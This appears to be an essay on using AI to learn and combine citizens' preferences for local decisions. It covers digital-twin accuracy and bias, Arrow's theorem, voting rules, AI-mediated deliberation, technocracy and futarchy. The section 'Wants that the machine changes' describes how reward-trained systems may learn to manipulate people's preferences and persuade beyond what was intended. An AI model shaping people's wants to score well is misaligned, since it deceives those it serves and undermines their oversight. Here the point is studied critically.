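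Twins were slightly better at telling people apart. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.145 when the model had only demographic facts. Using other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not raise it above 0.232. Twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The average of all the twins' answers estimated the average human answer about as well as asking ten people would, which would be a very poor survey of a city of 100,000.

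The two teams probably disagree partly because they asked different questions. An interview about someone's life contains many clues to their views on religion or family, which the General Social Survey covers, but few to how they would react to an unfamiliar situation. Newer models may also explain some of the difference. With the interview and surveys, Park and colleagues' simulations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no personal information 64% of the time, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the uninformed model than to the people they represented. Many governing decisions raise questions that nobody has asked residents before, such as what to do with a particular site, so Peng and colleagues' test may be more relevant.

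Recent tests also found that models match groups better than individuals. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used people's earlier answers in a long-running survey panel to predict their later ones. This information brought the overall spread of predicted answers closer to the real one, especially on stable attributes and values, but was of limited use for predicting individual answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of people's answers to personality questionnaires, warns that a low average error can come from predicting near-average answers for everyone.

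Results for policies are somewhat better. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. He trained language models, now several years old, on the choices of half the participants and had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models also usually did better than assuming that left-wing people always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's, so they had picked up some preferences that voting for a candidate would hide. But all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree.

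### Errors that averages hide

For some purposes, predicting a whole population well is enough. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated Czech voters from their social backgrounds, and its error in the parties' overall vote shares was within the range of late pre-election polls. Gudiño-Rosero found that models could also make a small survey more informative. The answers of a random 5% of his participants explained only about 30% of the variation in how popular policies were with the whole group. Adding predicted answers for other participants raised this to about 75%.

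Predictions that are accurate overall can hide large errors about particular groups. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two language models predict how people voted in three American presidential elections. They gave each model a real voter's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, then compared its prediction with the vote that person reported. For the 5,141 voters in the 2020 sample, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted about 85% of votes correctly, and its overall Democratic share was only 3.1 percentage points off. But its Democratic share for Native American voters was 13.5 points too high. The other model, a small version of Meta's Llama, made almost the same error. The sample included only 89 Native Americans, so the size of the error is uncertain, and errors for racial groups varied from one election to another.

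The errors for men and women were more consistent. In all three elections, Claude predicted too few Democratic votes among men and too many among women, which made the predicted gap between them about three times its real size. When the researchers told Claude only a voter's gender, it predicted the same candidate every time. Claude also predicted too many Republican votes among people with no education beyond high school in every election.

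This was hard to fix. Asking Claude five times and taking the majority answer did not help, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters. Telling it not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled the error for Native Americans in the 2020 data, from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut Claude's largest gender error by 42%, but leaving out race increased the average error for racial groups by a similar proportion. It would have been hard to guess in advance which facts to leave out, and Qi and colleagues could find out only because they knew how people had actually voted.

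Other researchers have found the same exaggeration outside elections. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Americans' political views explained about 10% of the real variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation among simulated people. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the real variation and as much as 67% of the simulated variation. Such a simulation would often leave out conservatives who distrust banks and socialists who trust them.

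People with unusual political views seem to fare badly as well. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that models predicted the votes of centre-left and progressive groups best and those of groups at the political edges worst. Something similar can happen when voters state their own views and a model recommends a party. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model's advice matched a calculation based on experts' ratings of the parties for just under 70% of the German voters it advised. The model recommended the far-right AfD much more often than the calculation did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and BSW. The experts' ratings don't settle whom anyone should vote for, but advice that rarely recommends some parties could affect an election.

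More personal information reduces some of these gaps. With demographic facts alone, the accuracy of Park and colleagues' models differed by 6.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups. Adding the interview and surveys reduced the gap to 2.7 points. People's own consistency over two weeks differed by 3.5 points between education groups, so the remaining gap is not alarming. But somebody has to collect this information from the people the models have the least data on, and they may be the hardest to reach or have the most reason to distrust anyone recording their life story.

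### Wants that people form as they answer

People may not have settled wants to measure. In a 1971 study, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had a fixed ranking of the gambles, both questions should have produced the same order. Slovic and others came to think that people often construct their preferences as they answer, so the method of asking affects the result.

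The effect of Social Security numbers on prices is further evidence of this. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions. This may also explain some of the inconsistency in Park and colleagues' survey, where participants changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, though carelessness and real changes of mind must have contributed too.

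For the empty school site, this means that people might favour the clinic when asked "clinic or park?" but the park when asked how much tax they would pay for each. Neither result need be a mistake, and if there is no correct one, a cleverer machine could not find it. Whoever chooses the question then has some control over the answer. Some wants are firmer. The mountain families in the Poudre district knew they did not want longer bus rides, and it is hard to imagine a wording that would have changed this. A machine could help to tell firm wants from weak ones by asking the question in several ways and reporting where the answers disagree.

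People can also firmly want something because they have given up on something better. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that people's wants often adapt to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He therefore doubted that satisfying those wants was a good measure of how well a society treats people. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to expect little and take pleasure in small mercies, so they can seem contented even though they lack education or decent health care.

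A neighbourhood that has never had a clinic might therefore ask for one less often than a neighbourhood that has just lost one. A perfect digital twin would reproduce this difference, and a system that relied on such twins would give the least to people who had learned not to ask for much. But it would be dangerous to let a machine or an official dismiss people's stated wants as merely adapted, because almost any inconvenient opinion could be dismissed on the same grounds. Sen also looked at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can read or live in good health. A city could do this and still ask residents what they want, perhaps after showing them what a clinic had done for a similar neighbourhood.

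### Wants that the machine changes

A system that talks to people while learning what they want can also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sets out this problem mathematically. In the usual model, a person's reward function stays fixed while the machine acts. The paper lets it change, partly in response to the machine, so the same outcome may be worth more or less to the same person later. A system trained to satisfy people can then succeed either by finding residents a better plan for the site or by making them easier to please. The paper shows that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence of this kind, even if nobody intended it.

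It is hard to write down a goal that avoids this. A system that serves people's initial wants will ignore anything they learn later, while one that serves the wants they end up with gains by shaping them. The paper compares eight natural definitions of serving a person whose wants change. All eight may either allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

AI systems are now good enough at persuasion for this to matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Some talked to an AI and others to a person, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international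 competition. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. Of the participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on which group the person came from.

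The AI seems to have won by giving more information faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching. AI also influenced behaviour in another experiment, where it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

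These systems were instructed to persuade, and a city would presumably tell its own system to listen. But a system that learned to favour residents who agree with it could bring more of them to agree, perhaps just by choosing which facts to mention. Changing someone's mind with information isn't necessarily wrong, since a resident who has learned what a clinic would cost may have a better idea of what she wants. The city could keep the system's messages short and publish what it tells people, or have a separate system conduct the survey so that the one proposing plans gains nothing by making residents more receptive. It could also survey a random group of residents who never talk to the system and check whether their views diverge over time from those of residents who do.

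### Speaking for oneself

Even if a twin predicted a resident's opinion perfectly, she would still have reason to give it herself. She may know something that is not in her profile, such as that the clinic's proposed entrance floods every spring. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued, in writing about prices and planning, that much of the knowledge a decision depends on is scattered among individuals in this way. The resident can also explain why she wants the clinic. If she wants it because her father can't travel to the hospital, a free minibus might suit her better than either option, but a prediction that she would pick the clinic would not reveal this.

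She can also correct a misunderstanding, but only if she knows about it. *Habermolt* (2026), which examines a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, warns that agents that misrepresent people could distort collective decisions while making participation look wide. The people affected might never notice. The errors in Qi and colleagues' study would also have gone unnoticed if nobody had recorded the real votes. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) therefore recommends that AI help citizens express and understand views rather than speak for them.

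Asking people also lets them give consent, which a prediction cannot give for them. Even if a bank's model is 99% sure that a customer would accept a loan, she owes nothing until she agrees to it. Her agreement matters because she gives it and could have refused, and the same seems true of a resident who agrees to have her child's school closed. This reason for asking people would remain however accurate twins became.

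However, people can be wrong about what they want, and they often mispredict how they will feel about a result. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found in 1998 that young academics overestimated how unhappy they would be in the years after a university refused them a permanent post. Parents may likewise overestimate how unhappy a school closure will make them, or underestimate how much they will miss the school. A machine could use records from earlier closures to show them how other families felt a year later. Its forecast would be better informed than theirs, but they could still judge whether their own case was different.

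People may also know what they want and still misstate it. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses how members of a group might reveal their preferences strategically to the AI agents representing them. A resident who mildly prefers the clinic has a reason to tell her agent she desperately needs it, at least if she expects her neighbours to exaggerate too. Predictions from her past behaviour are harder to manipulate, though she might change her behaviour once she knew it was used to predict her preferences.

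A sensible arrangement would use predictions as drafts. From a long list of proposals, a twin could pick out those its owner seems likely to care about and suggest an answer to each, which the owner could accept or change. Busy people would probably accept most suggestions without reading them, so the city would still need to ask some of the same questions of a random sample of residents who had not seen any suggestions. The sample would need a larger share of people from small groups than the population has, because even Qi and colleagues, with only 89 Native American voters, could measure the error for that group only roughly.

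## Settling conflicts between what people want

Suppose an AI had exact data on what every resident of a city wanted. Residents would still disagree about whether to put a clinic, a park or new homes on the one empty school site. To choose, the AI would need a rule for combining their preferences, called an aggregation rule, and different rules can lead to different choices.

### Majorities that go in a circle

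Majority voting seems the obvious rule. Imagine that the residents fall into three groups of equal size:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Clinic (A) | Park (B) | Homes (C) |
| Group 2 | Park (B) | Homes (C) | Clinic (A) |
| Group 3 | Homes (C) | Clinic (A) | Park (B) |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the clinic to the park, groups 1 and 2 prefer the park to homes, and groups 2 and 3 prefer homes to the clinic. Whichever one the city builds, there is another that two-thirds of its residents prefer.

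The council might try to settle this with two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If it starts with the clinic against the park, the clinic wins and then loses to homes. If it starts with the park against homes, the final winner is the clinic, and if it starts with homes against the clinic, the final winner is the park. So whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result, even though everyone votes honestly and each vote has a clear majority.

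### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the whole group, and set four conditions:

- The rule must work whatever rankings people happen to have.
- The group's ranking must cover every pair of options and contain no circles. If the clinic is above the park and the park is above homes, the clinic must be above homes.
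- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too.
- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. What people think of homes cannot affect whether the clinic comes above the park. (Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, one person's preference between any two options becomes the group's preference, whatever everyone else wants.

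A simplified case shows why. Suppose a rule treats the three groups alike and the three options alike. By the last condition, it must then treat every two-to-one split in the same way. If it always follows the two groups, the rankings in the table produce a circle, and if it always follows the one group, they produce a circle in the opposite direction. The rule must therefore call every two-to-one split a tie. But this fails if group 2 adopts group 1's ranking while group 3 keeps its own. All three groups then prefer the clinic to the park, so the clinic must rank higher. Yet the groups split two to one between the clinic and homes, and also between the park and homes, so the rule ties both the clinic and the park with homes and therefore with each other, which is a contradiction. Arrow's full proof does not assume that the rule treats groups and options alike.

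Greater intelligence doesn't help, because any decider that works from rankings alone, whether a school board or a superintelligence, follows some rule that turns rankings into a result. The proof covers every such rule, including those nobody has thought of yet. Majority voting would produce no circles if residents disagreed only about how much to spend on the site and each preferred amounts closer to their own favourite. But people's preferences may not fit this pattern.

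People who design voting systems usually give up the last condition, which leaves them many rules to choose from. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters, which we can apply to the school site:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Clinic, park, homes |
| 4 | Clinic, homes, park |
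| 9 | Park, homes, clinic |
| 4 | Homes, clinic, park |
| 2 | Homes, park, clinic |

Three voting rules, each with serious defenders, produce different winners from these same ballots. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, here homes, and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices, so the clinic beats the park by 12 to 11. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so homes win with 25 points against 24 for the park and 20 for the clinic. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Most voters prefer the clinic to the park, most prefer the park to homes, and most prefer homes to the clinic. Because these results conflict, the rule drops the one with the narrowest majority, the clinic's 12 to 11 over the park, and the park wins.

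### How strongly people want things

Rankings leave out how much people care. A machine that knew everyone's wants exactly could use scores instead, and Arrow's theorem would no longer stand in its way. Suppose each group scores the options from 0 to 10:

| | Clinic (A) | Park (B) | Homes (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 19 | 12 |
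| Total with group 3's scores doubled | 16 | 19 | 22 |

These scores fit the circular rankings, but now the park wins easily because group 1 likes it almost as much as the clinic. However, adding them up treats a 10 from group 3 as equal to a 10 from group 1. If the people in group 3 live in overcrowded flats, they may want homes twice as badly as anyone in group 1 wants a clinic. Doubling group 3's scores makes homes the winner, and any multiplier above 1.7 would be enough.

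An AI cannot work out from people's choices, even between gambles, which scale to use for comparing how strongly different people want things. Scoring everyone's options from 0 to 10 does not solve this, because it treats the gap between a person's best and worst options as equally important for everyone, whether that gap is a place to live or a pleasanter walk to work. Somebody has to make a value judgement about how much one person's want should count against another's.

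The economist Lionel Robbins was an influential opponent of comparing different people's satisfaction in the 1930s, and many economists still avoid it. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that everyone makes these comparisons. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which friend would enjoy it most, and officials ask a similar question when they decide whom to help. He argues that people get different amounts of satisfaction from the same circumstances because of their genes, upbringing and experience. If we knew the psychological laws involved, a single formula, V(A, R), would give the satisfaction of anyone with characteristics R in circumstances A. We know the formula only roughly, so we will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but there is still a correct answer that we are trying to estimate. Harsanyi admits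 that some cases may be hopeless, such as whether the admirers of a very obscure kind of abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

If he is right, part of the comparison is factual, and a machine that knew more psychology than the council might do that part better. But his formula needs a unit that means the same for everyone, and no measurement of behaviour or brains can supply one without an assumption about which signs of satisfaction count as equal. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, takes its unit from an older idea, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, which might at least be measurable. However, someone who notices very small changes would have more of these units, and deciding that she should therefore count for more is a further value judgement.

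People can also agree on the comparisons and still disagree about what to do with them. Harsanyi wanted to add up everyone's satisfaction, which requires comparing how much each person would gain. The philosopher John Rawls wanted to do the best for whoever is worst off, which requires comparing how well off people are to begin with. If the clinic would help comfortable pensioners a great deal and the homes would help the city's poorest families somewhat less, adding up satisfaction favours the clinic, while Rawls's principle favours the homes.

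*Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes a passage in which Harsanyi argues for adding up people's satisfaction. If you were choosing for a society in which you had an equal chance of being any member, your expected satisfaction would be the average of everyone's, so he thought it rational to choose whatever makes that average highest. Rawls thought that people choosing without knowing their place in society would refuse to gamble with their whole lives and would protect those in the worst position. Learning more facts about the society's members would not show an AI whether to follow Harsanyi or Rawls.

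### A rule designed to win votes

Researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind used AI to design a rule for sharing money and asked people to vote on it. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes the investment game they used, which had four players. In each of ten rounds, players received some coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. In most versions, one player received more coins than the other three. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. If everyone gets an equal share, players can benefit from the others' contributions without adding their own, and contributions fall. Paying players in proportion to what they put in avoids this but preserves the advantage of whoever started with more. A third familiar rule, liberal egalitarianism, pays players according to the fraction of their own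 coins they contribute.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players, and predicted each player's vote from what that player got back relative to their starting coins. An AI then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players. The resulting rule resembled liberal egalitarianism, except that players who contributed less than about half their coins got almost nothing back. In the main test, 2,508 people played under the AI's rule and one of the others, then voted on which to play again for money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against proportional payment and 54.5% against liberal egalitarianism. The AI's rule had no reliable advantage over liberal egalitarianism when the starting coins were most unequal. In a further test, 61 people practised dividing the fund for about an hour and were paid £2 for each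 vote they won. Of the 244 players who compared them with the AI, 62.4% still voted for the AI.

A version of the AI trained on perfectly rational imitation players did worse. In unequal games it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who were a majority, but the richest player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost. This suggests that the original version benefited from being trained on how people really behave, as well as from its ability to search.

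The researchers told the AI to win votes, which they counted by simple majority, so it did not work out for itself what would make a rule good. They acknowledge that this could let a majority override a minority, but say the danger was less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumbered the advantaged ones. They also reject the idea that their results support "AI government". The players did not know who had designed the rules, and might have voted differently if they had.

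*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that relies less on researchers' ideas. It starts with a random rule, has people vote between two runs of it, trains a better rule on their votes and repeats. After about seven cycles, it produced a rule that was more popular than strong ones designed by people. But it still needed people's votes, and Tacchetti and colleagues say that researchers must decide which people to ask and how to combine their preferences.

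### Statements that a divided group can accept

A machine may do more good by reducing a conflict before anyone votes on it. DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements for groups that disagree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports tests of it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Typically, five people each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule chose among the drafts using those predictions. The members ranked the drafts they were shown, criticised the winner and then ranked revised versions.

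In 75 groups, one extra member wrote statements to compete with the machine's and could earn a bonus when the group preferred them. People chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, so vagueness probably doesn't explain the preference. The human writers were not professional mediators, and a skilled mediator might have done better.

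The discussions also changed opinions. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase among people who only read one another's opinions. But Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation may explain the change more than AI does.

The researchers also checked whether the machine gave too little weight to minority opinions. In divided groups, an average of 29% of people were in the minority. Measured by their wording, the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, and the revised ones 36%. People still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions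 on Brexit did not change. The machine does not check facts, so a group with ill-informed opinions may get an ill-informed statement.

Several critics object to its aim, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises their arguments. Volpe objects that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the method of aggregation all build in a view of what discussion is for. This is plainly true of the aggregation. Tessler and colleagues gave each member's predicted ranking equal weight and chose a rule under which near-identical drafts do not split the vote. Those choices are reasonable, but the designers made them before the group met. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the experimental results and calls for AI to support the human side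 of deliberation.

A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), partly answers the worry about consensus. It describes common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not personally believe it. A good statement might therefore set out what the group agrees and disagrees on, and leave the disagreement for next time. For the school site, such a statement could save the council a lot of argument. Residents might all want step-free access and no tall buildings, but they would still have to choose between a clinic, a park and homes.

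Generative social choice tries to represent disagreement fairly instead of reducing it. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues (2023) start from people's free-form opinions and produce a short list of statements that represents them in proportion. Their method builds on an idea called justified representation. For a list of five statements, this requires that whenever a fifth of a city's residents could all agree on some statement, at least one of them approves of something on the list. Fish and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee that covers every statement anyone could write, including those nobody has proposed. They use a language model to write statements that a given set of people would like and to predict how much each person would like a new statement. The proof assumes that the model does both well, so the guarantee weakens if the model misjudges what people want.

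*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) reports that the earlier work produced five statements representing American opinion on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method of its kind so far with provable guarantees of representation, but notes that any explicit rule imposes one definition of representation. Proportional lists are better suited to a report to the council than to a final decision. If the city asked for three statements from the three equal groups, it could get one for the clinic, one for the park and one for homes, which would be fair to everyone but would not decide what to build on the site.

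### Conflicts settled inside the machine

AI companies already combine people's conflicting preferences when they train their systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the company trains the system to score well on those predictions. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this method assumes there is one correct way to score answers and that people's judgements reflect it with random error. When people disagree because they have different values, the training blends their judgements in a way that is hard to see and that nobody may have chosen.

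Some standard versions of this training implicitly use the Borda count, a rule whose result can change when near-identical options are added. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the general problem with diners who choose a restaurant by counting first choices. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%. But if someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins. A chatbot can produce dozens of nearly identical answers, and a machine that drafted plans for the school site could similarly change the result by offering three slightly different parks.

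Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule openly. A jury could rank each set of answers, and a published rule could combine the rankings before training. Or a model could predict how each person in a representative sample would rate an answer, or the system could hold a simulated vote among such people for each reply. They also suggest building several systems for groups with very different values, but recognise that a national government may need one system for everybody. They report no experiments, and they leave open who should count as affected by a system and whether everyone's judgement should have equal weight. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later work, including proofs that alignment methods break desirable rules of aggregation under certain conditions.

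People who know the rule may also lie about their preferences. Suppose three people rate an answer out of ten and the system uses the average. Two of them say 6, and the third honestly thinks 3. If she says 3, the average is 5, but if she says 0, it drops to 4, closer to what she wants. If the system uses the median (the middle rating) instead, lying doesn't help her, because the result is 6 either way. The median is safe from this kind of exaggeration because it ignores how far the outer ratings are from the middle, but this means a city that used it would also ignore a minority's desperate need, even if they reported it honestly.

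### Who chooses the rule

A machine whose job is to serve people's wants may not be able to choose the aggregation rule by asking people which one they want. If they disagree, it needs another rule for combining their opinions about rules.

Suppose the 23 voters also vote on which rule to use, and care only about what happens to the site. They know that instant runoff leads to the clinic, ranked pairs to the park and the Borda count to homes, so they rank the rules exactly as they rank the options. If the machine counts these ballots by instant runoff, instant runoff wins, just as the clinic did. The same happens with the other two rules, so the vote only confirms whichever rule the machine started with.

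The machine could instead pick a rule for its merits, such as resistance to lying or to near-identical options, but it would have to decide which merits matter most, because rules that do well on one test often do badly on another. That decision is a value judgement, like the one about group 3's scores. A superintelligence might make it very well, but residents would still need a reason to be bound by it.

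The machine can make some progress without circular reasoning. If every resident prefers one rule to another, it can discard the worse one. It could also look for a fourth plan for the site, perhaps homes above a clinic with a garden behind, that everyone prefers to the other three. And residents could choose the rule before they know what it will decide. A resident who expects hundreds of decisions over the next 20 years, and cannot tell which side she will be on, has less reason to favour the rule that gets her a clinic this year. Residents would probably still disagree, but about what is fair rather than about the site.

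Human institutions have not solved this problem either. Arrow's theorem applies to the Buffalo board as much as to any computer, and the board's 5–4 vote was decisive only because it already had a rule that a bare majority wins. Cities inherit such rules from law and custom, and change them by following the existing rules. The chain of rules for choosing rules stops at something that enough people accept, and no proof shows that it is the right place to stop. A machine could work under a rule adopted in the same way. It could also count the same ballots under several reasonable rules and report when the results differ, which councils rarely do. For the 23 voters, it would report that the clinic, the park and the homes each have a good claim to have won, and the council would have to explain why it preferred one of them.

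## Forecasting results and choosing policy

A council has to know what effects a clinic, a park and homes would each have before it can defend its choice between them. Many people who would not let a machine settle conflicts between residents would gladly let it forecast these effects. This suggests a compromise in which people set the goals and machines find the best means of reaching them.

### What a perfect forecast leaves open

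A standard way to compare policies is to list the possible outcomes of each one, multiply the probability of every outcome by its worth, and add up the results:

V(policy) = Σ P(outcome | policy) × W(outcome)

P is the probability of an outcome if the government adopts the policy, and W is how good or bad that outcome would be. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) divide decisions in the same way in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They treat AI as an improvement in prediction, which supplies P. They use "judgment" to mean working out the payoffs, which supplies W. Their meaning is narrower than Weizenbaum and Smith's.

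Suppose a region could replace its two local hospitals with one central hospital. A machine forecasts, with perfect accuracy, that the central hospital would save four more lives a year, that 5,000 people would each have to make one longer journey a year, and that nothing else would change. If L is the value of saving a life and J is the burden of one longer journey, the net benefit of the change is 4L − 5,000J a year. The central hospital is therefore better only if saving a life matters more than avoiding 1,250 longer journeys. No forecast includes that comparison, so two people could accept everything the machine predicted and still disagree about whether to build the central hospital.

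Most people would put a life far above 1,250 journeys, and some governments have official figures. In recent years the US Department of Transportation has valued preventing a death at more than $13 million and an hour of a traveller's time at roughly $20. At those values, preventing one death would be worth making about 1.3 million journeys half an hour longer. But officials had to decide to use these figures, which come largely from the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs. They also had to decide whether a child's life should count for more than a 90-year-old's, and whether it matters if the people who travel further are mostly poor. A machine could estimate what residents think about these questions, but where they disagreed it would need a rule for combining their views.

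Attitudes to risk are value judgements too. Under the formula, a 1% chance of 400 deaths is as bad as four certain deaths, unless whoever sets W counts deaths in a single disaster as worse than the same number of separate deaths.

Better forecasts may make human judgement about what people want more important. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult, so improving one makes the other more valuable. But judgement takes effort, because someone has to work out how good or bad each possible situation would be. If ten separate things might or might not happen after a hospital closes, there are 1,024 possible outcomes. A machine can estimate a probability for all of them in minutes, but no council will discuss what each is worth.

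### Sætra's AI technocracy

A technocracy is a government in which experts in science and technology hold power. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, considers giving the experts' role to AI, which would make policy and not just advise on it. His argument has three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and that finding those values is the first purpose of politics. The second is that society should then carry out the policies that best serve those values. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, including complex social and economic problems. Sætra does not claim that AI could do this in 2020, and he says his paper is void if the third premise never comes true.

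To set technical questions aside, Sætra imagines that a society discovers a "magical decision box". People give it goals and constraints, and it produces policies. Careful tests have shown that it does much better than human experts and have found no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He then considers five objections to using it.

One objection is that people need to take part in politics to live well, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. Sætra replies that most citizens take little part now, and that more of them might understand politics and join in if it dealt only with fundamental values. A related objection is that people will not accept a government as legitimate unless they participate in it. He answers that an AI technocracy would leave everyone equally free to debate society's direction and equally excluded from making policy. Equal exclusion would still be a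 loss, because voters can now remove a government over a policy they dislike, such as its hospital plan, even if they share its values.

Some people think that machines cannot be moral and so should not make decisions that affect anyone's wellbeing. Sætra says that this, taken literally, would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance. He thinks the real concern is accountability, and he proposes making the AI's producers legally responsible or setting up a human council to supervise the AI.

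The remaining objection is that people cannot control a system they do not understand. Sætra replies that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that they can judge the system by its results. This is convincing for traffic lights, which produce results every day, but much less so for a pension reform, whose results may take 40 years to appear. A good record can also mislead when conditions change. Sætra mentions that many systems trained on normal behaviour had problems during the Covid-19 pandemic, and he requires backup arrangements that let people step in.

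Sætra concludes that the objections fail if people keep democratic control of society's fundamental goals. The hospital example shows why this condition is hard to meet. Nearly everyone holds the fundamental values of saving lives and keeping care within reach, but these values don't determine whether a life is worth 1,250 journeys. Either citizens have to set that figure and thousands like it, so that politics still involves more than debating fundamental goals, or the machine sets them and makes value judgements that bind people. Sætra accepts, following the philosopher Arne Næss, that technical questions are political too, which makes it difficult to say where the machine's job should begin.

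### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In 2000, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed another way to separate goals from means. He called it futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Citizens elect representatives who define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets determine which policies would raise it.

For the hospitals, the region's representatives might define a welfare score from 0 to 100, with fixed weights for deaths, travel time and anything else they care about. Traders could then buy a contract that pays $1 for each point the region scores in ten years' time if it builds the central hospital, and refunds them if it keeps the local hospitals. A second contract would pay out if the region keeps the local hospitals and refund traders if it builds the central one. If the first trades at $62 and the second at $58, traders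 expect a higher score with the central hospital, so the region builds it. Anyone who knows better can make money by correcting the price. AI systems could do the trading, or a trusted AI system could replace the market.

Futarchy deals with the 1,250 journeys more openly than Sætra's technocracy, because the representatives must weight travel time before anyone can bet. But the prices may not measure a policy's effects. Suppose traders believe the region will build the central hospital only if inspectors find the old buildings unsafe. The price of the first contract will then be low, because unsafe buildings are bad for the region's score, even if a central hospital would be the best response to them.

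AI forecasts have the same problem. In an example from *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, Claude Opus 5 estimated about a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion if the United States passed a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026, and an 8% chance if it did not. The model's explanation was that Congress was very unlikely to pass such a law unless something terrible had already happened. A politician who saw only the two estimates might conclude that a pause causes disasters.

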